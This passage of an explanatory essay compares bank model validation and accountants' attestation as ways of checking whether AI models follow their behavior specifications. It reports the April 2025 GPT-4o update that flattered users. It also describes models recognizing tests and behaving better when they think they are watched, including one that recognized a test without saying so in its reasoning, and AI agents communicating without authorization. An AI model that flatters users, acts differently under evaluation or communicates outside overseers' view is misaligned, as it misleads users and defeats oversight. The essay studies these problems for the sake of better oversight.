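Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of answer *i* before and after the change. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets of answers have nothing in common.

In one experiment, researchers asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 50 times to name the best music album ever. At the lowest of three randomness settings, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90 percent of the time and *Abbey Road* 10 percent. When the prompt described the user as American, the shares became 36 and 64 percent. The distance between the two sets of answers is half the sum of the changes in share, ½ × (0.54 + 0.54), or 0.54. Describing the user as female raised the share for *The Dark Side of the Moon* to 100 percent, a distance of 0.10. With only 50 runs of each prompt, a change from 45 answers to 50 is borderline evidence of a real difference, although the share also rose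 at the other two settings.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino also tried a task with a correct answer. They described a borrower with an income of €60,000 and annual debt payments of €24,000, and gave the model rules under which he was a medium risk. The model sometimes called him a high risk, depending on how they worded the question. With one wording, it wrote "High risk" in some answers and then corrected itself in the explanation. The researchers sorted the answers by hand. For that wording, every answer was correct if they considered the whole text, but some were wrong if they counted only the first classification. The right way to count depends on how the answers are used, because a loan officer would read the correction, but software that extracts the first line would record the wrong category.

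A bank could use the same method to compare prompt wordings meant to prevent bad answers, such as false promises of refunds. In the album experiment, the answer to avoid was *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Saying "I don't like" the album in the prompt reduced its share of answers from 90 percent to zero at the lowest randomness setting, while calling it overrated reduced the share only to 74 percent.

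The method can't show which answers are undesirable, so a large distance may be an improvement. It also covers only the prompts that validators think to repeat, and 50 or 100 runs will usually miss a rare failure.

For monitoring over time, Garcia-Lorite and Merino allow a comparison with either the previous period or the original baseline. Validators would benefit from using both. If the share of compliant answers falls by two percentage points a month, each monthly change looks minor, but after a year the share is 24 points below the baseline.

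### Comparison with the previous version

Developers often test a new model against the one it replaces. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from real use. Such a comparison does not require deciding what score is good enough, and it is less sensitive to a grader that is always too strict or too lenient.

The grader's errors don't cancel completely, though. If the breach rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the grader in the earlier example will flag 3.8 percent of answers instead of 2.9 percent, so the validators will see an increase of about 30 percent when breaches have doubled.

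Validators also have to give both versions the same test. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare its latest results with scores from earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Validators should therefore keep old answers and grade them again whenever the grader changes. They also need a fixed minimum standard, because a new model can match the old one even when both are bad.

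### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's worst known failure to notice flattery before a release came with an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version had looked good in comparisons, but it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

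OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The results of the company's standard tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version also seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages it.

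OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model before launch. Some testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favorable measurements, and it released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

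The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so a tendency to please people too much could look like success at both stages.

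After release, OpenAI monitored user feedback and its own internal signals. Within two days this monitoring showed that something was wrong, but many people had already used the faulty model. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

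The testers resembled bank validators who had competence but not enough influence, and they had no measurement to support their unease. OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to staff testing, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes would give a tester's objection more weight, although OpenAI's managers would still decide whether to accept it.

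### When a model recognizes a test

A model can behave differently when it recognizes that someone is testing it. OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of some tests of models' behavior. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, but the effects on its behavior had so far been modest.

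Recognizing tests more often matters only if a model's conduct changes with it. Anthropic studied this in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing internal features related to suspicion that a situation was fake. Misaligned behavior then rose from zero to between 1 and 9 percent, according to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. Reading a model's written reasoning is an incomplete check, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes recognized a test without mentioning it there.

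Suppose a model breaches a provision in 0.2 percent of the tests it recognizes and 1 percent of all other conversations. If it recognizes 60 percent of the tests, validators will measure a breach rate of 0.52 percent, about half the rate in actual use. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting this bias.

Pre-release results are therefore provisional, especially if they are much better than the results after release. Validators can make tests harder to recognize by using real conversations. In the study by Williams and colleagues, models judged simulated conversations to be tests about as often as they judged real conversations to be tests, and far less often than they did traditional tests. Validators should still grade a sample of real conversations soon after release and investigate any large difference from the pre-release results.

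### What should trigger a new validation?

New model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the clearest reason to validate again. Training can change behavior unintentionally, as it did in an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had tested several of the update's components separately and found each beneficial, so validators need to test the combined model. They should also check the grader on the new model's answers, because a different style may cause new grading errors.

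A change to the system prompt can matter as much as a change to the weights. Chan attributes the antisemitic comments that Grok made in July 2025 to an unauthorized change to its system prompt. Developers and deployers therefore need to control who can edit system prompts. After a small edit, validators could rerun the tests for the provisions it might affect, along with a short general set to catch effects they didn't anticipate.

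An AI system also needs new tests when it gains new tools. If a bank connects its fee assistant to the payment system, the earlier tests provide no evidence about how the assistant handles payments, so validators have to test the new permissions before any customer can use them.

A change in users is easier to miss because nobody has edited anything. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Suppose a model breaches its specification in 4 percent of conversations about personal advice and 0.5 percent of all others. If personal advice grows from 2 to 20 percent of conversations, the overall breach rate will rise from about 0.6 to 1.2 percent. Validators can track the mix of topics and decide in advance how large a shift requires new tests.

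A model can change without notice, particularly when a vendor runs it. A bank could ask its assistant the same 200 questions 20 times each every night and compare the answers with a baseline. If the answers suddenly differ much more from the baseline, staff can ask the vendor what changed and limit the assistant to simple questions until they have validated it again.

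## How does validation differ from an accountant's attestation?

Validators write for the company that relies on a model, whereas a practitioner who attests to a claim, usually an accountant from an outside firm, writes for people who have to decide whether to believe the claim.

Accountants attest to more than financial figures. *Attest Engagements* (2016), an older standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), lists "behavior" as a possible subject and gives corporate governance and compliance with laws as examples.

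### From claim to report

US accountants follow the attestation standards (the AT-C sections) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The international counterpart is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The process is much the same under both.

Suppose a software company sells small banks AI assistants that answer questions about fees. It claims that from January to March, its assistants gave the correct fee in at least 99 percent of answers. The company is the "responsible party", and the assistants' answers are the "subject matter". The criteria for judging the answers are the banks' fee schedules and some written rules for counting an answer as correct. The intended users of the report are banks that might buy the product. Here the company hires the accountant, called the "practitioner", but a bank could instead.

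Before accepting the work, the practitioner must be independent, have a team with the right skills, and judge whether the criteria are suitable. The IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable, and available to the intended users. If the company's criteria left out every conversation that ended in a complaint, they would be neither complete nor neutral. The practitioner should ask the company to change them and normally decline the work if it refuses. He should also decline if he expects the company's limits on his access to prevent him from reaching a conclusion.

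The two sides then agree on the terms in writing. The practitioner considers how large an error would have to be to matter to the banks, finds out how the company calculated its figure, and looks for ways it could be wrong. For example, staff might be able to delete conversations before anyone counts them. He tests the controls meant to prevent this, draws 2,000 answers from the logs and compares them with the fee schedules. If 10 are wrong, he has good evidence that the true error rate is below 1 percent. He must consider evidence both for and against the claim. He also asks the company to confirm in writing that it has given him all the relevant information it knows of.

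If the evidence supports the claim, the accountant issues an unmodified conclusion. If he finds that the company left out one bank because it had loaded the wrong fee schedule there, he could issue a qualified conclusion, which accepts the claim "except for" that bank. If the omission undermines the whole claim, he issues an adverse conclusion. If he cannot get enough evidence, he may have to decline to give a conclusion, or resign. His report identifies the criteria, summarizes his work and describes any significant limits on what anyone could measure. He has no duty to keep testing after he signs it.

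US practitioners used to need a written claim from the responsible party before they could do such an examination. *Providing flexibility to CPAs*, from Minnesota's society of accountants (MNCPA), notes that companies could find it hard to make claims about new or complex subjects. Under a standard that took effect in June 2022, practitioners can measure the subject matter themselves in a "direct examination" (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA's New Direct Examination Engagements Standard Uses a Practitioner's Expertise*, 2020). The company still has to accept responsibility for the subject matter, according to *SSAE-21* by the audit firm Linford & Co. So a developer that has never measured how often its model breaks its specification could hire a practitioner to measure this.

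### Levels of assurance

The US standards cover examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures, which O’Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements* calls levels of service.

An examination provides reasonable assurance. The accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states positively that, in the accountant's opinion, the company's claim is correct in all material respects.

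A review provides limited assurance. The practitioner might question staff, check whether the monthly figures look plausible, and read a small sample of answers. He concludes only that nothing came to his attention to suggest the claim is materially wrong. If he read 100 answers and the true error rate was 2 percent, twice what the company claimed, he would have a 13 percent chance of seeing no errors. The IAASB requires him to tell readers that the assurance is "substantially lower" than they would get from a full examination.

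In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner performs tests that the parties have chosen and reports the results without giving a conclusion. He might report, for example, that he asked the assistant 300 listed questions and that 297 answers matched the fee schedule. The banks then have to decide whether those were the right questions. US accountants count this work as attestation, but the IAASB does not consider it assurance. A company could still advertise that an independent accountant had tested its assistant, and many customers would not know that he had expressed no opinion.

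### Point by point

| | Validation in a bank | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | The bank that uses the model | Often the company making the claim, sometimes a customer |
| Who relies on it | The bank's managers and directors | The report's intended users, often outside the company |
| Access to the model | Full for the bank's own models, less for a vendor's | As agreed, but too little access rules out a clean conclusion |
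| Technical skill | Modeling and knowledge of the business | Gathering and judging evidence, plus enough knowledge of the subject |
| Freedom to question the criteria | Can challenge the model's purpose, design and thresholds | Decides whether the criteria are suitable, then applies them |
| Power to stop use | Yes, if the bank grants it | None, but can refuse a clean conclusion |
| Continuity | Lasts as long as the bank uses the model | Covers a stated date or period |
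| Publication | Usually confidential | Goes to the intended users and may be public |
| Cost of a bad report | Mostly falls on the bank, and perhaps on the validator's career | May include lawsuits, discipline and a lost reputation |

Validators can address questions beyond the ones they were asked. The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC wrote in 2026 that sound validation "clarifies appropriate use". For example, a validator might conclude that a bank can use an AI assistant for checking accounts but should not use it for mortgages. An accountant attesting to a client's claim about checking accounts has no reason to test mortgages. The accountant can still delay a launch by refusing to give a clean conclusion if customers insist on seeing one before they buy.

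Technical skill is a challenge for accounting firms. Under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard, the partner in charge needs extensive training in assurance and enough knowledge of the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. The partner can hire an expert to grade a model's answers, but has to assess the expert's competence, objectivity and work, and stays responsible for the result. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using outside experts, and the changes apply to engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026. Practitioners who are not accountants may use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants.

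Even in finance, assurance goes out of date. When a company sells securities, its auditor often sends a "comfort letter" to the banks underwriting the sale. In it, the auditor may state that nothing has come to its attention to suggest, for example, that the company's long-term debt has risen since its last accounts. According to Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026), US auditors can currently give this assurance only for dates less than 135 days after the last period they audited or reviewed. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), proposed in November 2026 to replace the fixed limit with one based on companies' filing deadlines. If an AI developer replaces its model every two months, an annual report on a single version will be out of date for most of the year.

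Underwriters collect comfort letters partly as evidence that they investigated properly, in case investors sue over errors in the offering document. Someone who relied on an attestation may also be able to sue the practitioner, depending on the country and the terms of the engagement. That possibility gives the practitioner a reason to be careful, whereas borrowers rarely sue a bank's validator.

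### One claim, two reviewers

Suppose a developer says, "Our model does not flatter users into false beliefs."

A validator at the company would start with the specification and the training. She would ask whether the training rewards the model for pleasing users, as OpenAI believed had happened with its GPT-4o update. She would then write 1,000 questions with objective answers and ask each one twice, once neutrally and once as a user who favors a wrong answer. Perhaps the model answers the neutral version correctly but agrees with the mistaken user in 45 cases. When the user repeats the mistake several times, the number might rise to 130, with most of the new failures concerning health.

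The validator writes an internal report with her findings. In it, she recommends that the company give users' ratings less weight in training and keep the model out of its health product until a new version passes the tests. She might also object to the claim itself, because it covers only false beliefs and the model often praises bad business plans.

An internal validator could miss a problem because she thinks about flattery the same way her colleagues do. If everyone at the company regards a warm, evasive answer as good manners, she may not test whether users take it for agreement. Managers could also reject her recommendations, and nobody outside the company would know.

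An outside practitioner could not accept the claim as the developer worded it, because it does not define flattery or specify a model version or period, and the logs do not record what users came to believe. The closest existing work is probably an examination of whether a company complied with specified requirements. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 601*, an older standard for such work, the company must accept responsibility for its compliance and evaluate that compliance itself, and enough evidence must exist or be obtainable.

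The developer therefore narrows its claim. It now says that from January to March, when users of its app stated a false factual belief, version 5 of the model endorsed the belief in less than 1 percent of cases, as graded under a published guide. The practitioner checks that the logs are complete and draws 1,000 of these conversations. He has experts grade them without seeing the developer's grades.

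If the model endorsed the false belief in four conversations, he can support the claim, because a model with a true rate of 1 percent would have only about a 3 percent chance of doing that well. With five endorsements, that chance would be about 7 percent, so he would probably want more evidence.

Outsiders can see from the accountant's report that someone independent has checked the developer's figure. But if 20 of the 1,000 conversations were about health and two of the four endorsements were among them, the rate for health would be 10 percent, though the sample would be too small to measure it precisely. The accountant can raise this with the company, but the claim is about the average rate, which is within the limit.

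The accountant could also miss failures if the software he uses to find conversations recognizes only openly stated beliefs. It would overlook a user who hints at a false belief over 30 messages while the model's replies gradually come to support it. The report does not cover version 6, which the company may release in April.

### The case for each

The best argument for validation is that it can change the model. In the example, the validator found the weakness on health and proposed a restriction before the model could mislead anyone in the health product. The practitioner's conclusion was correct, but it did not protect those users. He also had no say in the 1 percent limit. If the developer had claimed a rate below 5 percent and met it, the practitioner could have attested to that too, whereas the validator could object that one bad answer in 20 is far too many.

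Outsiders have little reason to trust a validation team whose reports they never see. They can't tell a team that regularly stops bad releases from one that approves everything. The public learned how JPMorgan had approved its faulty value-at-risk model only because the bank lost billions and the Senate investigated. A developer could publish its validation reports, but it would be tempted to leave out the unfavorable ones.

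An outside practitioner can see evidence that the public cannot, and reports to people the company does not control. *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?* (Usvyatsky, 2026) gives an example from Meta's accounts. Whether a data center venture in Louisiana belongs on Meta's balance sheet depends on who controls it, and that depends on agreements that investors cannot read. Meta's auditor, EY, reviewed the agreements and described its work in the audit report. Usvyatsky found this useful, though she noted that EY left out details about how Meta and its partners share decisions. Users of a language model are in a similar position to those investors, because they cannot read the developer's logs.

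Attestation also forces a company to replace a claim too vague to test, such as "our model is honest", with one that specifies a model version, a period and a rate. The company chooses which claims to submit, though, so a developer whose model flatters users might commission a report on something else. The practitioner also depends on fees, often from the company he is examining, which can discourage him from challenging it.

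### The inspection record

The PCAOB regularly inspects the firms that audit US public companies and publishes the results. In 2025, its inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found serious deficiencies in 23 percent of them, which the PCAOB lists in Part I.A of its inspection reports (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
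|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The rate for all firms was 46 percent in 2023, according to the PCAOB.

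A deficiency of this kind means that, when the firm signed its report, it "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion". For example, an auditor may have accepted a company's estimate of how many customers would pay their bills without testing it. The estimate might still be right, and the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* stresses that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The center represents the audit profession, but the point is fair. The deficiency is still a serious failure, because investors relied on an opinion without enough evidence behind it. An audit with no findings was not necessarily good either, since inspectors review only parts of each audit.

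The rates also don't apply to audits in general. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) explains that the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because it considers them risky. If 20 percent of 200 risky audits were deficient, compared with 5 percent of 800 others, the overall deficiency rate would be 8 percent. Inspectors who looked only at the risky audits would report 20 percent.

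The sudden improvement has raised suspicion. EY's rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent in a year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that the Big Four's overall improvement was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. The calculation assumes the inspected audits were chosen at random, but most were not, so a change in how the PCAOB selects audits could also have contributed.

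Another possible explanation in the post is that the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post describes this explanation as speculation, because the law keeps most of the inspection process confidential. The PCAOB's chairman says his staff are trying to identify what caused the results.

Brokerage firms' auditors did worse. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The PCAOB also inspects examination and review engagements at brokerage firms. These engagements are closer to the attestation a developer might commission, and their deficiency rates also fell, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

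This record should lower expectations for attestations about AI. Financial auditors have had decades to develop their methods, and inspectors still find that many lack enough evidence for their opinions. Practitioners grading AI conversations for flattery would have much less experience. But the record does not show that attestation is worse than validation, because nobody publishes a comparable deficiency rate for banks' validators.

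### Attesting to the validators' work

Companies already combine an internal assessment with an outside attestation in their financial reporting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Under section 404, a public company's managers assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also attest to the controls. In 2001, a year before the act passed, the Journal of Accountancy used managers' written statements about such controls as an example of a claim that an accountant could attest to.

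One such control might require two employees to approve any payment above $50,000. The auditor considers whether the design makes sense, since two approvals offer little protection if both employees report to the person requesting the money. He then selects 40 payments and checks that each has both approvals. The PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, an archived standard, distinguished between examining only a control's design and also examining whether the control works in practice. A reader needs to know which examination the auditor did, because a company can design a good control and then ignore it.

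A developer could treat its validation function in the same way. Its managers might state that validators test every release before launch, grade 5,000 real conversations a month, and never report to the people who train the model, and that only the chief executive can overrule them, in writing. A practitioner could then attest that the function worked this way throughout the year.

Like a bank's internal auditor, the accountant would check the validators' independence and trace what happened to their findings. If the AI company released ten versions, he could compare each launch date with the date of the validation report. He might find that one version went out two days before the validators finished. Customers would learn this without seeing the company's confidential test results. A similar check at JPMorgan could have found that the developers never completed the fixes the bank's reviewers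 had asked for.

None of this would show how the model behaves. Suppose the validators' grader detects open praise for a false belief but misses quiet agreement, so it catches only half of the failures. The validators would report that the model endorses false beliefs in 0.8 percent of cases, when the true rate is 1.6 percent. If they ran every test on time and without interference, the practitioner could still truthfully report that the function worked as described. A practitioner who attested only that OpenAI had run its planned tests on the GPT-4o update might have found nothing wrong, because those tests did not cover flattery.

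In financial reporting, the auditor also audits the accounts, so investors don't have to rely on the controls alone. A developer could come closer to this by asking for two conclusions, since the IAASB allows a practitioner to report on separate aspects of a subject at different levels of assurance. The practitioner might give reasonable assurance that the validation function worked as described, and limited assurance on the rate of false endorsements after having their own experts grade a sample of conversations. If the experts graded quiet agreement correctly, they might find that the company's reported rate was too low. The practitioner would still be testing only the conduct that the company had chosen to make a claim about.

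## Who would validate an AI developer's model, and who would supervise the validators?

A few outsiders now examine AI developers' safety work from inside the companies, an arrangement that Anthropic compares to bank supervision. They mostly review severe risks, such as cyberattacks or the loss of control over a model, and they cannot stop a release. The developer's own staff still do most of the work of checking whether a model follows its behavior specification.

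### Proposals for bank-style review

Many banks organize risk management as "three lines of defense". For the default model, these would be the lending unit, the validators and the internal auditors. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, applied the scheme to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that companies building the most capable models needed internal auditors. He wrote that dangerous capabilities can emerge unnoticed and that developers did not seem to follow best practices in managing risk. He also warned that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if individual auditors can recognize bad practices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covered practical questions,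 such as how much technical information auditors need and how often they can audit without disrupting the company.

Other proposals give the job to governments. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that regulators closely monitor whether developers follow broad safety principles, perhaps with some regulators working permanently in developers' offices. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, drew directly on bank supervision, which combines a right to inside information with discretion to act on it. Under his plan, the law would require developers to submit to supervision before carrying out certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings, delay a release and, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

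*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying mainly on private auditors with deep access to confidential information. The auditors would verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own safety and security policies, regulations and industry best practices. The lowest of the proposal's four levels of assurance matches the best reviews AI developers undergo today. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

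None of these proposals is built around a behavior specification. Brundage and colleagues come closest, because their audits would cover unintended behavior, such as a model harming a user by pursuing the wrong goal. Their auditors would test a specification's ban on helping with biological weapons because it is clearly a safety policy, but a rule that the assistant should admit when it can't follow an instruction might not count as one. An auditor could therefore do everything Brundage and colleagues recommend without testing much of the Model Spec.

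### Review inside the developers

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews evidence about severe risks and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

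Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 left comparable decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, includes Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new version abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable.

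These policies concern catastrophic risks, so a model could comply with them and still flatter its users. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI made model behavior a more explicit part of its release decisions by promising to let behavior problems block a launch. It did not say that anyone independent of its managers would decide whether to block a launch.

Internal reviewers have the best access and probably the most relevant skills. They have weaker incentives to challenge the company's models, because their pay, and often the value of their shares, depends on the company's success. OpenAI's board committee formally has real influence. As with a bank's validators, a release it had delayed against managers' wishes would be better evidence of that influence.

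### Outside reviewers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In one case, according to thezvi, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Such criticism is useful because a developer can reach the right conclusion by bad reasoning and then use the same reasoning on a more dangerous model. But the reviewers start from a document that the developer wrote. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

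In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, citing the precedent of supervisors who work inside banks. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge about access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

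Anthropic put its pledge into practice on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the first team with this access and says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

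Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can object publicly without revealing the removed information. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

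The evaluators could review a model's conduct, because a published specification is arguably one of a company's commitments. But METR's task is to assess risk, and Anthropic has not said that this includes checking compliance with its constitution. The work planned by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, looks more relevant. Reuters reports that this work includes assessing whether models behave as intended, which is close to what a bank's validators do.

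On September 29, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hired a weak auditor would not be breaking the law. It is not known to cover behavior specifications.

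| | Is conduct against a specification in scope? | Incentives | Competence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety review | Partly at OpenAI, since its 2025 promise | Weakened by pay and shares | High | Formal power to delay at OpenAI's board committee |
| METR's reviews of risk reports | Only where it affects severe risks | Separate employer, but the developer picks the reviewer | High | Published criticism |
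| METR's embedded team | Possibly, as a commitment | As above | High, but only six people | Published criticism and daily contact with staff |
| White House accord | Not named | Signatories choose their auditors | Depends on the auditor | No legal force |

State legislators have gone further toward requiring review. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. Anthropic supported it and similar bills in California and New York, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These bills mainly concern transparency about severe risks, so an auditor would presumably examine ordinary conduct only if the developer's safety plan mentioned it. A legal duty gives auditors some influence because the developer cannot simply cancel the audit. But an annual audit would go out of date as quickly as an annual attestation.

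The 2025 version of California's SB 813 provided for private bodies to certify AI developers and gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection could make developers want certification, but a certifier that depends on their fees has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, provided for a state register of AI auditors. A register could help customers avoid unqualified auditors, but it would not require anyone to test a model. Neither bill made a behavior specification the standard for review.

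### Is an embedded evaluator like a bank examiner?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) identifies three things that bank supervisors have and Anthropic's evaluators lack. A bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay over a disagreement. The supervisor can escalate through a known sequence of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. The supervisor can also act, for example by freezing a product or making the bank raise more capital.

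Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is harsher, arguing that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. The right to publish without a veto addresses part of the criticism, but not the point about authority.

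Staffing is also a problem. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, predicted that six evaluators would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Reading 5,000 conversations a month to check conduct, at four minutes each, would take them another 333 hours, about two people's full working time.

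Anthropic admits that the comparison with banks is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Its evaluators may also work for competing developers, so it generally withholds its models' design from them. Bank examiners also see competitors' secrets, but they are public officials, and the findings they send a bank are confidential. A bank can therefore show them an embarrassing report without expecting it to become public. AI developers' reviewers publish their findings, which is partly why developers negotiate over access.

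Because examiners' findings are confidential, the public cannot tell whether examiners are doing their job. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did not know how many unresolved findings examiners had against the bank. A supervisor of AI developers could publish a summary and keep technical details private, but someone would have to decide which facts the public needs.

Working in the same building seems less important. According to the LessWrong essay, the OCC tends to station examiners permanently at large banks, while UK supervisors tend not to. Large banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports to their supervisors, who spend most of their time reading them. A supervisor of AI developers could similarly receive test results and incident logs every day, which might help it recognize serious problems sooner. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May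 2026 that AI agents in the company's tests were communicating without authorization, but did not understand how serious this was until an audit in July.

### Why capital is hard to copy

Banks also have to hold capital, which absorbs losses and makes risk expensive for their owners. The standard formula for a bank's expected loss on a loan is

expected loss = chance of default × share lost after default × amount owed

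If a borrower has a 4 percent chance of defaulting on a $20,000 loan, and the bank would lose half the money in a default, the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $400. The bank can cover this by charging more interest. It holds capital to cover losses in years when they are much worse than expected.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula to AI agents. They work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm spreads. If an agent has a chance *h* of doing harm at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of doing harm at least once in *T* steps is

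1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm at each step has about a 4.9 percent chance of causing harm over a 500-step task.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can do for AI agents what capital does for banks. A bank's losses are all in money, so it can add them up and hold one reserve against the total. An agent might leak medical records, delete a database and send a payment to the wrong person, and there is no agreed way to measure these harms in a common unit. More importantly, a reserve cannot make leaked records secret again. They conclude that companies have to prevent irreversible harm instead, for instance by never giving the agent access to the records.

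This argument is convincing about repairing harm, but capital also changes a bank's incentives, and money can still change a developer's. Courts award damages for injuries that nobody can undo, and insurers price such risks. If a developer needed insurance to release a model, a bad validation report could raise its premium. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes safety buffers and coordinated reporting, modeled on bank rules introduced after 2008, for risks that build up across developers.

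### When someone else bears the loss

Nagaraj and Lee describe model risk management as a discipline for cases where the institution using a model bears the consequences of its errors. This is largely true of the default model, because the bank loses the money if the model approves bad loans.

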